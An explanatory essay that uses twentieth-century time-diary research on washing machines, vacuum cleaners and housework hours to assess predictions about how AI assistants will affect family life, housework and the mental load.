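# What the History of Household Technology Suggests About AI Assistants and Family Life

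## Predictions about AI at home, and how history can test them

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational system, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions, makes plans and increasingly carries out tasks for its user. Many families now have one at home, on a phone, a laptop or a kitchen speaker, and sellers, parents and researchers disagree about how it will affect family life. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners, telephones and television prompted similar disagreements, each arriving with promises of free time or warnings about the family. Historians, sociologists and economists have since measured much of what followed. Their findings can help test today's predictions, as long as the new device affects a household in the same way as the older one.

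### What AI does in homes in late 2026

Most use of AI at home is mundane. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults. In the survey, 42% used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. About a third had a smart speaker, and 13% had a vacuum cleaner that uses AI. Tutoring made up roughly a tenth of ChatGPT messages by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

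A few households go much further. Axios' *AI moves into family life* describes Jesse Genet, a former startup chief executive with a blended family of seven children. Genet's AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction) shop for groceries, help run the homeschooling schedule and handle legal and financial paperwork. The same article mentions a Lurie Children's Hospital survey in which 81% of parents had used AI for parenting tasks, and a New Yorker profile of an Ohio mother who confided in Alexa. Firms also sell family assistants, which manage calendars, school messages, meals and errands, and AI companions, which offer conversation, emotional support or a simulated relationship.

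Estimates of how many people use AI privately vary with the question. In May 2026, 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) names parents of minor children among the groups with striking growth. Ipsos had found in March that half of adults used an AI service weekly. In *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, Edelman reports that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. Yet the Pew survey had already found 24% using chatbots daily in February. Some of that gap probably comes from wording. Pew asked people how often they use chatbots, while the polls behind Edelman's figures asked about days of use in the past week, and people may describe their usual use as more frequent than they would count in a particular week.

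NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) measures AI use for personal activities separately. Between April and November 2025, the share of people who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. In the European Union, 25% of people and 44% of young people used generative AI for private purposes in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in Euronews (2026). Private use also seems to exceed use at work. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which 33.7% of respondents had used generative AI outside work and 26.4% of employed respondents had used it on the job.

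None of these figures measures housework. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), for instance, counts any activity outside a paid job as personal use, so asking for a joke or a film recommendation is included along with planning a week's dinners. In a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 57% of American adults said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, but only 4.5% reported using it instead of hiring a person, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). Among households earning under $25,000, 40% reported some use, compared with 77% of those earning $150,000 or more.

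### Housework, care and planning

Economists call unpaid household work household production, or home production. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, takes the definition from Margaret Reid, who in 1934 described unpaid activities that "might be replaced by market goods, or paid services". The test is whether a household could in principle pay someone else to do the job. Cooking, cleaning, shopping and household management therefore count, but eating does not. Some activities are harder to classify. Ramey leaves out gardening and playing with children, counts care for relatives who live elsewhere, and warns that small differences in classification could change an estimate by a couple of hours a week.

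Care work means looking after children, the sick, disabled people and the old, whether paid or unpaid, so it overlaps with household production. The mental load, which researchers also call cognitive labour, is the anticipating, planning, deciding and checking that keeps a household running. For example, someone has to notice that a school trip needs a signed form. Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* notes that this work still falls mostly on women. A conversational assistant can help with it more directly than with any other part of housework.

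Much of the historical argument depends on the difference between the time one unit of a task takes and the total time a family spends on the task. A labour-saving device cuts the time or effort for one unit. Standards are the amount and quality of a household service that people expect, such as how often they change the sheets. If a machine halves the time a load of laundry takes and the family then washes twice as many loads, the machine saves labour on each load, but the family spends as much time on laundry as before.

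### Eight predictions

Sellers promise that AI assistants will give families time back. In September 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse, which turns a subscriber's chats, feedback, email and calendar into a daily set of updates. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote that the average American household spends "nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics, and errands". Simo added that wealthy people had always had assistants to help with such things, and that OpenAI would make that support available to everyone over time. The company's announcement, quoted by Platformer, promised help "so you can get back to your life". Simo gave no source for the 20 hours and did not estimate how many of them Pulse would save. A product that reads email and calendars can help with the logistics and some of the errands, but people still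 have to do the rest of the domestic work. Jane Alexander, who runs a company building an AI aid for college admissions, complained to Axios that "it can't do the dishes."

Others expect assistants to raise standards instead. In *Home Maintainer, Guardian or Companion?*, Martens, Vanden Abeele and De Wolf (2025) compared developers' promises with empirical research on smart devices. They cite a 2023 study by L. K. Aagaard as finding that these devices raise expectations of cleanliness and comfort. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan made a similar argument about washing machines in *More Work for Mother* (1983). The evidence on smart devices comes from products such as robot vacuums and thermostats. Applying it to assistants assumes that a family will start to expect better-planned meals once planning them becomes effortless.

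Predictions differ on whether AI at home will make the division of housework fairer. Jathan Sadowski, Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy argued in 2024 that smart homes may reinforce the traditional division, partly because someone must install and update the devices and tidy the floor before the robot can clean it. Martens and colleagues accept this risk but also point to homes where a new device opened chores to negotiation and changed who wanted to do them, which could make the division fairer. Another worry is that an assistant will lighten a mother's mental load without the father taking on any more of it. Julia Freeland Fisher of the Clayton Christensen Institute, an American think tank, told Axios that AI self-help is another way of telling mothers that "help is not on the way", meaning help from other people.

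Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu argued in 2005 that appliances were "engines of liberation" that let women move into paid employment. Theirs is the best-known argument in economic history for the hope that machines will free carers for paid jobs. Anne-Marie Slaughter and Avni Patel Thompson made the nearest equivalent prediction about AI, though a more cautious one, in Project Syndicate in 2024. They predicted that an assistant for caregivers would free time and energy for empathy, creativity and connection, rather than for paid work. Even if it did free that time, carers might still use it for paid work.

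A bolder forecast is that machines will take over care itself. Martens and colleagues cite a 2011 article by Amanda and Noel Sharkey for the idea that robots could give children care that working parents have less time to provide. They cite other research for the hope that monitoring will let old people live independently for longer. Slaughter and Patel Thompson, by contrast, think that working out which parts of care to automate will teach people which parts should stay human.

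Rainie and Anderson found that 69% of American adults expect AI to weaken bonds between people, and almost half of those expect it to do so "a lot". These figures measure worry and are weak evidence of whether it is justified. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, raised a more specific concern with Axios, that AI can remove some of the friction through which teenagers learn to handle other people, uncertainty and conflict, at an age that matters for social skills. Maheux also said that broad claims are hard to make because so much depends on the details.

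The psychologist Sherry Turkle goes further and expects machines to displace human company. In 2007 she wrote about "pretend empathy" and warned that people might come to avoid real relationships as too messy and too hard to control. Companies are clearly interested in selling machine companions. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that OpenAI's first hardware device would be a screen-free speaker intended as a humanlike companion for the home.

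Finally, families may come to depend on devices and the firms behind them. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39% of language-model users said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers. Sadowski and colleagues argue that smart devices bring a commercial logic into the home, where a landlord or service provider may end up controlling them. Even Sarah Dooley, an enthusiast who founded the parenting business AI-Empowered Mom, told Axios that families pay for cheap AI "with our data, with our stories, with our privacy".

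### Diaries, accidents and archives

To learn whether a machine saved time, researchers need to know how people spent their days, and people are poor at remembering. Ramey contrasts recall surveys with time diaries. In a recall survey, people answer questions such as how much time they usually spend on housework in a week. In a time diary, they record their activities through a day, typically in intervals of five to fifteen minutes. A week has 168 hours, but in several recall studies that the time-use researchers John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey reviewed, the activities added up to between 187 and 250 hours.

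Answers to recall questions can add up to more hours than a week contains because people answer each question separately. A parent who cooks for an hour while minding a toddler can count the hour twice, and people may remember an unusually busy week as a typical one. A diary that allows one main activity per interval cannot total more than 24 hours a day, but it can leave out a second activity. If someone plans a birthday party while driving to work, the diary records only the driving, so diaries tend to miss much of the mental load.

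Old diaries are also unrepresentative, since no American time-use study from the first half of the twentieth century had a nationally representative sample. John Leeds, for example, studied 60 Pennsylvania families between 1912 and 1914. All earned at least $1,000 a year and lived in houses rather than apartments. They had on average one more child than the national figure, and only 12 kept records. Ramey uses regressions on grouped data from larger diary studies to adjust for differences such as age, education and number of children. Ramey considers the adjusted early figures for housewives fairly good, but those for men, children and employed women rest on far fewer studies.

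Even a perfect diary cannot show what caused a change. Families that bought a washing machine early were probably richer than their neighbours, and might have lived differently from them even without the machine. Researchers can avoid this problem with a natural experiment, in which an accident, such as a hill that blocks a broadcast signal or a delay in issuing a licence, determines who gets a technology. They can then compare otherwise similar places.

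A related method uses an instrumental variable, which is something that changes whether people adopt a technology but is assumed to affect the outcome in no other way. Blank and colleagues used one to study ChatGPT. From the browsing records of American households in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, they calculated how much of each household's browsing a chatbot could have helped with. For each standard deviation increase in this measure, households were 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. They used that difference to estimate the effect of adoption, and found more leisure browsing and no change in the time households spent on productive tasks online. The estimate is valid only if the 2021 habits did not lead to more leisure browsing by some other route. Controlling for demographics, region and the broad mix of browsing, as they do, makes this assumption more plausible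 but cannot prove it. The data also cover only home computers, so they leave out phones and everything people do away from a screen.

Archives and interviews are better for finding out why something happened than how much of it happened. Letters, advertisements, household manuals and people's own accounts can show what a family did with a new machine, who operated it and what visitors began to expect of the house. Advertisements need particular care because they record what a seller hoped for. For example, the "house of the future" that Monsanto, a chemical company, exhibited at Disneyland in the 1950s and 1960s is good evidence of what people were promised, including a microwave and a dishwasher to ease the chores.

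### What carries over from older devices

History can be most useful in showing the mechanism, meaning the steps that lead from a device to a change in family life. Ramey shows that in standard economic models better appliances can raise, lower or leave unchanged the hours people spend on housework, so researchers have to measure the effect rather than rely on theory alone. History also provides base rates, or how often predictions of a given kind came true. These are rough because there have been only a handful of major household devices, and because electricity, running water and appliances mostly spread through the United States in the same half-century, which makes it hard to attribute the changes that followed to any one of them.

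That evidence comes largely from American homes. A finding about suburban housewives with their own machines may not hold where families employ servants, share a home with grandparents or rely on public childcare.

A finding about an older device applies to a new one only if the new one shares the feature that produced the effect. An assistant on a phone does not replace physical labour as a washing machine did, so the effects of sparing women the scrubbing board are a poor guide to it. But if laundry grew because each load became easier, the same could happen to any task an assistant makes easier. The telephone connected two people, while an AI companion takes the place of one of them. Television sent the same programme to every home and could not respond to viewers. None of these machines, in its original form, stored what the family said. The device's location also matters, and Maheux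 distinguishes an AI device that a family uses openly in the kitchen from a chatbot that a child uses alone in a bedroom.

AI products also change faster than appliances did. A washing machine from 1950 did much the same job in 1960, whereas Simo promised at Pulse's launch that each new data connection would let the assistant do more. Adoption has been quick too, as Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* reports. The browsing records that Blank and colleagues analysed end in 2024, when home use mostly meant typing a question into a chatbot, so they reveal little about a household like Genet's, where agents do the shopping.

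## Did household appliances save time?

Household appliances greatly reduced the time some tasks took, but their effect on total housework hours is much harder to find. Full-time housewives in the United States worked about as long at home in 1965 as in the 1920s, although electricity, running water and appliances had reached most homes in between. Women's hours then fell sharply within a decade, while men's rose for most of the century. Researchers still disagree about how much appliances contributed to these changes.

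### One load of washing

In 1945–46 the Rural Electrification Administration, the federal agency that brought power to American farms, studied how electrical equipment changed laundry work for 12 farm wives, who wore pedometers. *The household equipment revolution*, by Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, reports that washing a 38-pound load by hand took about 4 hours and ironing it took another 4.5. With electrical equipment, washing took 41 minutes and ironing 1.75 hours, a total saving of about six hours. One of the women, Mrs. Verett of Floydada, Texas, walked well over a mile to wash and iron a load by hand, and 665 feet with the electrical equipment.

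Twelve women is a small sample, and the test does not isolate the effect of the washing machine. Mrs. Verett also received a dryer, an electric iron and a water system with a heater, so some of the saving came from no longer carrying and heating water. The starting point is also unclear, because Adamopoulou and colleagues describe the earlier times as those for washing by hand but also mention that Mrs. Verett had previously used a gas-powered washing machine. Their source is a 1947 article in *Electrical Merchandising*, whose readers sold appliances. Still, the saving is so large that these problems are unlikely to change the basic result that electricity and piped hot water made a load of laundry much quicker.

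Sellers and magazines went from savings like these to promises about the whole week. In 1920 the *Ladies' Home Journal* told readers that appliances could save a family of four 18.5 hours of housework a week. Full-time housewives in that decade did a little over 50 hours a week, so the promised saving was about a third of their work.

### Full-time housewives from the 1920s to the 1960s

The best early evidence on total hours comes from studies that Congress funded through the Purnell Act of 1925. Department of Agriculture researchers collected time diaries from more than 3,000 housewives, most of them on farms, who recorded their activities day and night for a week. In a 1973 dissertation and a 1974 article in *Scientific American*, Joann Vanek compared twelve of these studies with a national survey from 1965 and found that housewives in the mid-1960s did slightly more housework than those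 in the 1920s.

Ramey went back to most of the original studies and found that their averages for time spent on housework were similar. They range from 47 to 56.5 hours a week, with a mean of about 52, excluding two small samples in which the researcher probably counted eating as housework. The averages differ little between farm and town, or between the 1920s and the 1950s. They exclude the 9 to 11 hours a week that farm wives also spent on farm work.

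The steady total conceals a large change in what housewives were doing. Ramey breaks the hours down by task for three groups with households of similar size:

| Hours per week | Farm housewives, 1920s | Town housewives, 1920s | Housewives, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and other food work | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Cleaning and home upkeep | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Laundry, mending and sewing | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
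| Looking after family members and others | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel and other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

Cooking, cleaning and clothing together took 44 hours a week on farms and 41 in towns in the 1920s, but 33 in 1965. Shopping, household management, travel and care took up the difference. Ramey attributes this shift to families buying more of their food and clothing ready-made. This saved time on cooking and sewing, but someone had to travel to the shops and pay the bills.

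Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, set out to refute Vanek using the original diaries, many of which had survived in the US National Archives. They compared these with more recent diaries of rural women and found a continuing decline in cooking and cleaning, partly offset by more childcare and shopping. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Vanek described total housework up to the 1960s, while Gershuny and Harms emphasized core housework over 85 years, including the steep fall after 1965. Time spent cooking and cleaning shrank, but if housework also includes driving to the supermarket, the total did not shrink for forty years.

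Gershuny and Harms also tried to explain the decline. Because the diaries carried names and addresses, they could find more than 93% of the women in the census and learn about their households. They then used an Oaxaca decomposition, which splits the difference between two averages into two parts. One part comes from differences in the groups' characteristics, such as number of children or amount of paid work, and the other from people with the same characteristics behaving differently. Most of the change was behavioural, and they attribute it partly to labour-saving technology. The method cannot confirm that attribution, because the behavioural part is whatever the measured characteristics fail to explain, so it also includes the effects of frozen dinners, easy-care fabrics and changed opinions about how a house should look.

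### Ramey's estimates for the whole population

Vanek's comparison covered only full-time housewives, and critics objected that the women who kept diaries in the 1920s were not typical. Ramey tried to address both problems. For housewives, Ramey started with a study by Maud Wilson, who had published hundreds of tables on how Oregon homemakers spent their time. The individual diaries behind the tables no longer exist, so Ramey ran regressions on the averages for 25 groups of women, 442 women in all.

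In these data, a woman with some high school education and no children did about 44 hours of housework a week. Each child added almost 2 hours. There were another 17 hours if the youngest was under one, or another 7 if the youngest was between one and five. Women who had not gone beyond elementary school did 6 hours more than the rest. Ramey then used the national averages for family size, children's ages and schooling from each census to calculate how many hours the typical married housewife would have worked. The estimate falls gradually from 58 hours in 1900 to 52.5 in 1960.

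Two checks support the method. The national survey of 1965 found 51.8 hours, very close to the estimate for 1960. Ramey also ran the calculation backwards, using the relationships in the 1965 data to predict the hours in Wilson's sample. The prediction was 51.8 hours, and the actual figure was 52.7.

However, this part of the series can show little about appliances, because no diaries exist for 1900. Ramey instead projects the behaviour of the 1920s back onto the families of 1900, assuming that only children and schooling made a difference, so the six-hour fall comes entirely from smaller families and better-educated women. If carrying water had added five hours to a housewife's week in 1900, this method could not detect it. The only independent check that early is Leeds' small Pennsylvania study, in which fairly well-off housewives estimated 56 hours from memory, compared with 56.7 in Ramey's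 series for 1910.

For everyone else, Ramey had to rely on scattered studies. A survey of more than 1,000 young working women in the early 1930s suggests that single women with jobs did only about 7 hours of housework a week, since nearly all lived with their families or in boarding houses where somebody else cooked. The figure for married women with jobs comes from much smaller samples, including 69 women in Rhode Island who averaged 25 hours. Farm wives in the 1920s also kept records for other members of the household, and they put their husbands' housework at two or three hours. From 1965 on, national diary surveys cover all these groups.

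| Hours of home production per week | 1900 | 1940 | 1965 | 1975 | 1985 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–64 | 46.8 | 41.9 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 28.4 | 29.3 |
| Men aged 18–64 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Whole population, including children | 16.4 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 17.0 | 18.5 |

Women's hours fell by about 6 in the first 65 years and by nearly 12 in the next 40. Most of the later fall came between 1965 and 1975. Men's hours rose by 13 over the century. Ramey kept these main results in the published version, *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009).

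Part of the fall in women's housework after 1965 came from more women having jobs by 2005, since women with jobs do less housework than women without. If the share with jobs had stayed at its 1965 level, the fall would have been about 8 hours instead of nearly 12, based on Ramey's averages.

Hours per person also rose partly because children, who do very little housework, fell from 40% of the population in 1900 to 25% in 2005. This change raises the average even if no adult does more housework. Hours per household fell by 38%, but the average household also had 44% fewer people, so the fall does not by itself show a large saving.

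The early figures for men and employed women are uncertain, so Ramey tested how much that matters. She doubled the 1900 hours of employed men, raised those of single working women from 7 to 17, and assumed that unmarried women at home did as much as wives. Together, these changes would add 2.6 hours to the average of 24.7 for all adults under 65. Adults' hours would then have fallen modestly over the century instead of staying roughly level.

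### Where the story of a collapse came from

Many economists believed in a much larger decline. The economic historian Stanley Lebergott estimated that housewives' work fell by roughly 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966. When Ramey checked his sources, she found that he had treated figures for the whole household as the housewife's alone. The figures came from Leeds' dissertation, which has one table showing that the housewife worked 56 hours a week and another that adds 46 hours by hired help and relatives, for a total of 102.

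This produced an estimate of more than 40 hours a week on preparing and clearing up meals alone. Comparing that figure with a 1960s housewife's hours makes the departure of a servant look like time saved by a machine. The figure also exaggerates the work done in an ordinary home, because households with servants did more housework in total. In one Department of Agriculture study, three-quarters of the urban households had hired help, while most of the rural ones had none. The urban households did 20 more hours of housework a week.

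Lebergott's other source was the writer and activist Charlotte Perkins Gilman, who in 1904 described a housewife working 12 hours a day, a number she had made up for a hypothetical example. According to Ramey, most economists who assumed a dramatic fall in housework were quoting Lebergott.

Researchers still cite figures like these. Adamopoulou and colleagues write that the average American household spent 58 hours a week on housework in 1900 and 18 in 1975, citing Greenwood's own earlier work. Ramey also estimates 58 hours for a married housewife in 1900, but 43.5 in 1975. Even if the 18 hours cover fewer tasks, the gap between the two 1975 estimates is too wide to support the claim that appliances removed two-thirds of the work.

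They also cite Middletown, the Indiana town that the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd studied in 1924. There 87% of housewives reported more than four hours of housework a day, compared with 14% in a 1999 follow-up. The Lynds asked women to estimate their hours from memory, which tends to produce overestimates. To gauge the size of the error, Ramey compared a 1978 survey that repeated the Lynds' questions with national time diaries from 1975. In the survey, 48% of working-class wives reported four hours or more on a weekday, while in the diaries 23% of mothers without a college degree did that much. If women overestimated by about the same amount in 1924 and 1999, the decline in Middletown could still be real, but most of it may have come after 1965.

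Popular accounts have also erred in the other direction. New Internationalist's *6 Housework Myths* (1988) put American women's housework at 60 hours a week in the 1920s and 70 in the 1970s. Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* more cautiously gave the average housewife 50 to 60 hours both in the early studies and half a century later. The early figure agrees with the diaries, but the later one is hard to reconcile with the national surveys of 1975 and 1985, in which married women without jobs averaged 43.5 and 42.4 hours.

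### Why the laundry figures disagree

Published figures disagree on whether the washing machine, the standard example of a labour-saving device, reduced the time spent on laundry. According to New Internationalist, American women spent 5.5 hours a week on laundry in 1925, when most of them washed by hand, and 6.25 after the washing machine arrived. In Ramey's table, by contrast, time spent on the care of clothing falls from more than 11 hours to 6.9.

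The two probably differ mainly because they measure different things. In the old diary studies, care of clothing included mending and sewing as well as washing and ironing. If laundry took about 5.5 of those 11 hours, sewing and mending took nearly 6. By 1965, 6.25 hours of laundry would leave well under an hour for them. Housewives could therefore have spent slightly longer washing and ironing but much less time on clothes overall, because they had started buying dresses and shirts instead of making them. This explanation combines numbers from different samples and is only approximate, but it fits what Ramey writes about ready-made clothing.

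Neither series alone shows the washing machine's effect. Garment factories account for much of the fall in time spent on clothing care. The rise in laundry time is consistent with the 83% time saving per load if families washed far more, and perhaps stopped sending washing out.

Laundry time did fall later. Between 1965 and 1975, married housewives cut laundry and clothing care by about 3 hours a week, after Ramey adjusts for family size and education. Most of the basic machinery was already in place by then, which is one reason Ramey wonders whether polyester did more to reduce laundry time than the washing machine.

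### Homes with and without the machines

Researchers debating Vanek's findings mostly compared one decade with another, assuming that later households had more machines. In *Appliances and their impact*, Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004) instead used the 1997 Australian time-use survey, which recorded both how people spent their days and which appliances they had. They concluded that domestic technology "rarely reduces women's unpaid working time" and is sometimes associated with more housework.

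Jonathan Gershuny and John Robinson had argued that technology significantly reduced women's routine housework between 1965 and 1985. In *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004), Gershuny replied to Bittman and colleagues that a difference between households at one moment is not evidence of a change over time. A couple who cook for six every night may buy a dishwasher, while a couple who mostly eat out may not. The first couple will probably still spend longer on the dishes. Researchers can adjust for the number of children, but surveys seldom record how much people like cooking or how much mess they will tolerate. Statisticians call such unrecorded differences unmeasured heterogeneity. Gershuny wrote that Bittman and colleagues knew about this problem but made the error anyway. He also disputed their claim that the Australian survey offered a unique opportunity, since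 many diary studies after 1980 had included questions about equipment.

Gershuny is right that the Australian result cannot show that buying a dishwasher gives a family more to do, and cannot rule out a time saving hidden by heavier use. But comparing decades is also difficult, because families, jobs, food and fabrics changed along with the machines. Nearly every Australian home had electricity and hot running water by 1997, so we can learn little from comparing owners with non-owners that year about how a first washing machine changed the work of a woman with a scrub board.

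The earlier American comparisons have the same weakness. Vanek and at least five of the researchers who ran the original studies noticed that women with electricity, plumbing and appliances did as much housework as women without them. Ramey ran a regression on Wilson's data and also estimated that electricity and plumbing had almost exactly zero effect. But the margin of error is about three and a half hours a week in either direction, so a modest saving could easily have gone unnoticed. Women with plumbing may also have had larger houses to clean, which could have hidden a saving.

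A better study would follow the same families before and after they acquired a machine and record their whole week. The Rural Electrification study followed women through the change, but it timed only the laundry.

### Water, coal and ready-made goods

Running water and the end of coal stoves are the changes most likely to have eliminated work entirely. According to Econlib (2003), only 24% of American houses had running water in 1890 and none had central heating, and the average household carried 9,000 gallons of water and 7 tons of coal a year. That is over 200 pounds of water and nearly 40 pounds of coal a day. Lamps also took time. Christine Frederick, an American home economist, recalled that around 1910 it took almost an hour a day to clean and fill the seven oil lamps in her Long Island house.

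A lasting saving of time is more plausible for carrying water and filling oil lamps than for laundry. When washing gets easier, people may want more clean clothes and so do more laundry. But people carried water and filled lamps only to get water and light, so those chores disappeared once pipes and wires supplied both. Families then used more water and light without having to carry anything.

Even so, this saving does not show up in total hours. The home economist Dorothy Dickins compared 80 white and 80 Black homemakers in small Mississippi towns in 1943. Both groups did about 53 hours of housework a week, although most of the Black families had no water supply in the house, and only two of the poorest 39 had a kitchen sink. Ramey explains findings like this by arguing that poor households produced less. They had fewer rooms to clean and ate more bought bread and canned food, and clean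 clothes and dishes were a luxury for them. On that account, a woman who had to fetch water used less of it and did less washing, rather than working more hours. Once she had running water, the gain may have been cleaner children and less physical strain, which total hours do not measure. The economist Lugauer compares appliances with easier travel in the University of Notre Dame's *Increase in number of working women due to appliance ownership*: "We don't spend less time traveling, we just travel to more places".

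The clearest drop in hours came between 1965 and 1975, well after most American homes had plumbing and electricity. Housewives' work fell by about 8 hours a week, or 7 after adjusting for family size and education. They saved 3 hours on laundry and clothing, about 2 on cooking and washing up, 1.6 on shopping, management and other tasks, and only half an hour on cleaning. Time spent on childcare did not change. Ramey suggests dishwashers, frozen "TV dinners" and polyester as possible causes, and mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement as alternatives. Of the three products, only the dishwasher is a household machine, while frozen dinners and polyester moved work from the home to food factories and textile mills.

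Other analyses of American time diaries show the same broad pattern. *45-Year Trends in Women's Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure* estimates that women's household work fell by 12.4 hours a week between 1965 and 2010. It fell by 16.6 hours for women without jobs and 6.8 for women with jobs. An analysis on The Society Pages of diaries up to 2012 also shows that women's housework fell steeply, with much less change after 1985, while both mothers and fathers spent more time on childcare.

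The total time spent on household work can change little even when particular chores take less time. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Social Trends, March 2009* (2009) reports that women's weekly laundry time fell from 3 hours 58 minutes in 1992 to 3 hours 23 minutes in 2006. General housework fell by about an hour, but childcare rose by 70 minutes. Women's total, including shopping, rose from 33 hours 22 minutes to 33 hours 43 minutes, and men's rose from 16 hours 55 minutes to 18 hours 19 minutes.

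### How much time an assistant could save

Speculation about ChatGPT led the sociologist Allison Daminger to revisit the argument over Vanek. In *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, Daminger expects to see slogans such as "Women rescued from calendar management hell!" soon. The laundry test suggests how to interpret them. A family assistant might well cut the time needed to plan a week's meals by as much as electrical equipment cut the time for a load of washing. The value of that saving would depend on how long people currently spend planning meals and what they do once planning takes less time.

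Diaries show people spending little time on household management. In the Australian figures for 2006, women spent 1 hour 10 minutes a week on it and men spent 49 minutes. If an assistant saved 83% of that, as electrical equipment did for washing, a woman would gain just under an hour a week and a man about 40 minutes. That is a small part of the nearly 20 hours a week that Simo cited. People probably spend more time planning than these figures show, since diaries miss much of the mental load. But thinking about dinner while driving takes no extra time, so an assistant that took over the planning would make the drive less tiring but save no time.

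An agent that orders the groceries could save more time than one that only keeps the calendar, since Australian women spent 6 hours 46 minutes a week buying goods and services in 2006, and men 4 hours 26 minutes. Women's time on household management more than doubled between 1992, when it was 28 minutes, and 2006. In the United States, time spent on shopping, management and travel had already more than doubled between the 1920s and 1965, while time spent on cooking and sewing fell. Assistants are therefore aimed at a part of housework that grew as appliances spread, and that washing machines and vacuum cleaners did nothing to reduce.

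We don't yet know whether AI assistants will shorten the household work week. Blank and colleagues found more leisure browsing but no cut in productive time online. People may have finished their errands faster and then taken on more of them, or the extra leisure time may have come from activities that browsing records don't cover, such as kitchen work. We would need a diary of the whole week to know which explanation is right.

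## Why easier tasks led to more output

American families washed and vacuumed far more once they had washing machines and vacuum cleaners, and historians offer two main explanations. Cowan argued that people raised their standards because machines made higher standards easier to meet. In *Why was there more Work for Mother?*, the economic historian Mokyr (2000) put more weight on new ideas about germs and diet, which persuaded people that a clean house would keep their children healthy. AI assistants make planning and paperwork easier, so Cowan's explanation applies to them more directly.

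### Sheets, shirts and rugs

In an article for Invention & Technology, Cowan described how the amount of laundry grew. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so someone had to wash and iron the whole shirt. Housewives used to put one clean sheet on each bed every week and move the old top sheet to the bottom, but they began changing both. Teenagers began changing their underwear every day instead of only at weekends. When no-iron fabrics arrived in the early 1960s, families started washing clothes at home that they had previously sent out. By the 1980s, according to Cowan, the average housewife was washing roughly ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. The time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964.

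Something similar happened with rugs. Families used to haul them outside and beat them twice a year. Once they had a vacuum cleaner, they cleaned the rugs every week, and in some homes every day. Many families also moved from a small apartment to a house and bought wall-to-wall carpet, so they had more floor to clean.

Early vacuum cleaners did not make the work lighter. One home economist strapped a device for measuring metabolism to a student's back and found that vacuuming a sample carpet took more energy than sweeping it with a hard broom. But vacuuming left the carpet cleaner, because much of the dust that a broom raised settled again a foot or two away. Households were therefore paying partly for cleaner carpets, which a comparison of minutes per carpet would not measure.

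"Rising standards" can mean that a family wants more than it used to, or that more families can have what only rich ones had before. Cowan wrote that by 1950 a housewife could provide alone the level of health and cleanliness that had required a staff of three or four in 1850. Mokyr points out that few people could live at that level when it took several servants. Some of the extra washing and vacuuming was therefore done by poorer families catching up, who may have wanted clean sheets all along but lacked the means to wash them.

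### Germs, vitamins and soap

Mokyr argues that people came to value housework much more in the last third of the nineteenth century, before electric appliances reached many homes. From the 1830s, statisticians collected evidence that disease was more common in dirty and crowded places. The germ theory of disease, which won acceptance after 1865, explained why, and between 1880 and 1900 researchers identified about one disease-causing organism a year. Around the time of the First World War, nutrition scientists linked rickets, pellagra and scurvy to dietary deficiencies. Doctors and teachers began telling mothers that they could have prevented a child's illness, which parents had often regarded as fate.

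In Mokyr's model, a household divides its time between housework, leisure and paid work, and does housework partly for its health. Mokyr writes the strength of the household's belief in that benefit as A − ε, where A is how well the best science of the day understands the effect of housework on health, and ε is how far the household lags behind the science. When A − ε is 0, the household sees no connection between housework and health, and when it is 1, the household judges the effect correctly. The household keeps cleaning until another hour of housework is worth no more to it than another hour of leisure. If A − ε rises, it will clean for longer, even if its tools stay the same.

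Many organisations worked to raise standards of cleanliness. Between 1857 and 1881 a British ladies' association for spreading sanitary knowledge gave out 1.5 million tracts and visited millions of homes. By 1911 most English schoolgirls were taking classes in domestic subjects. American soap makers founded a Cleanliness Institute in 1927, which supplied schools with storybooks, teachers' guides and free samples.

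A − ε can also exceed 1, in which case the household cleans more than its health requires. Mokyr thinks this probably happened. Women tried to sterilise their pots and pans, which was laborious and unnecessary, and as late as 1932 *Good Housekeeping* explained how to disinfect picture frames. After the Second World War antibiotics made infections much less frightening, and he suggests that people may then have relaxed their standards. That could explain part of the later fall in housework, whereas Cowan's argument about easier tasks cannot, because the machines kept improving.

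Mokyr acknowledges that nobody can measure A − ε, which is the weakness of his theory. Historians know what the pamphlets advised, but they have much less evidence of how many floors people scrubbed because of them. He also accepts that higher incomes and easier work explain a substantial part of the puzzle, so his theory adds to Cowan's more than it replaces it.

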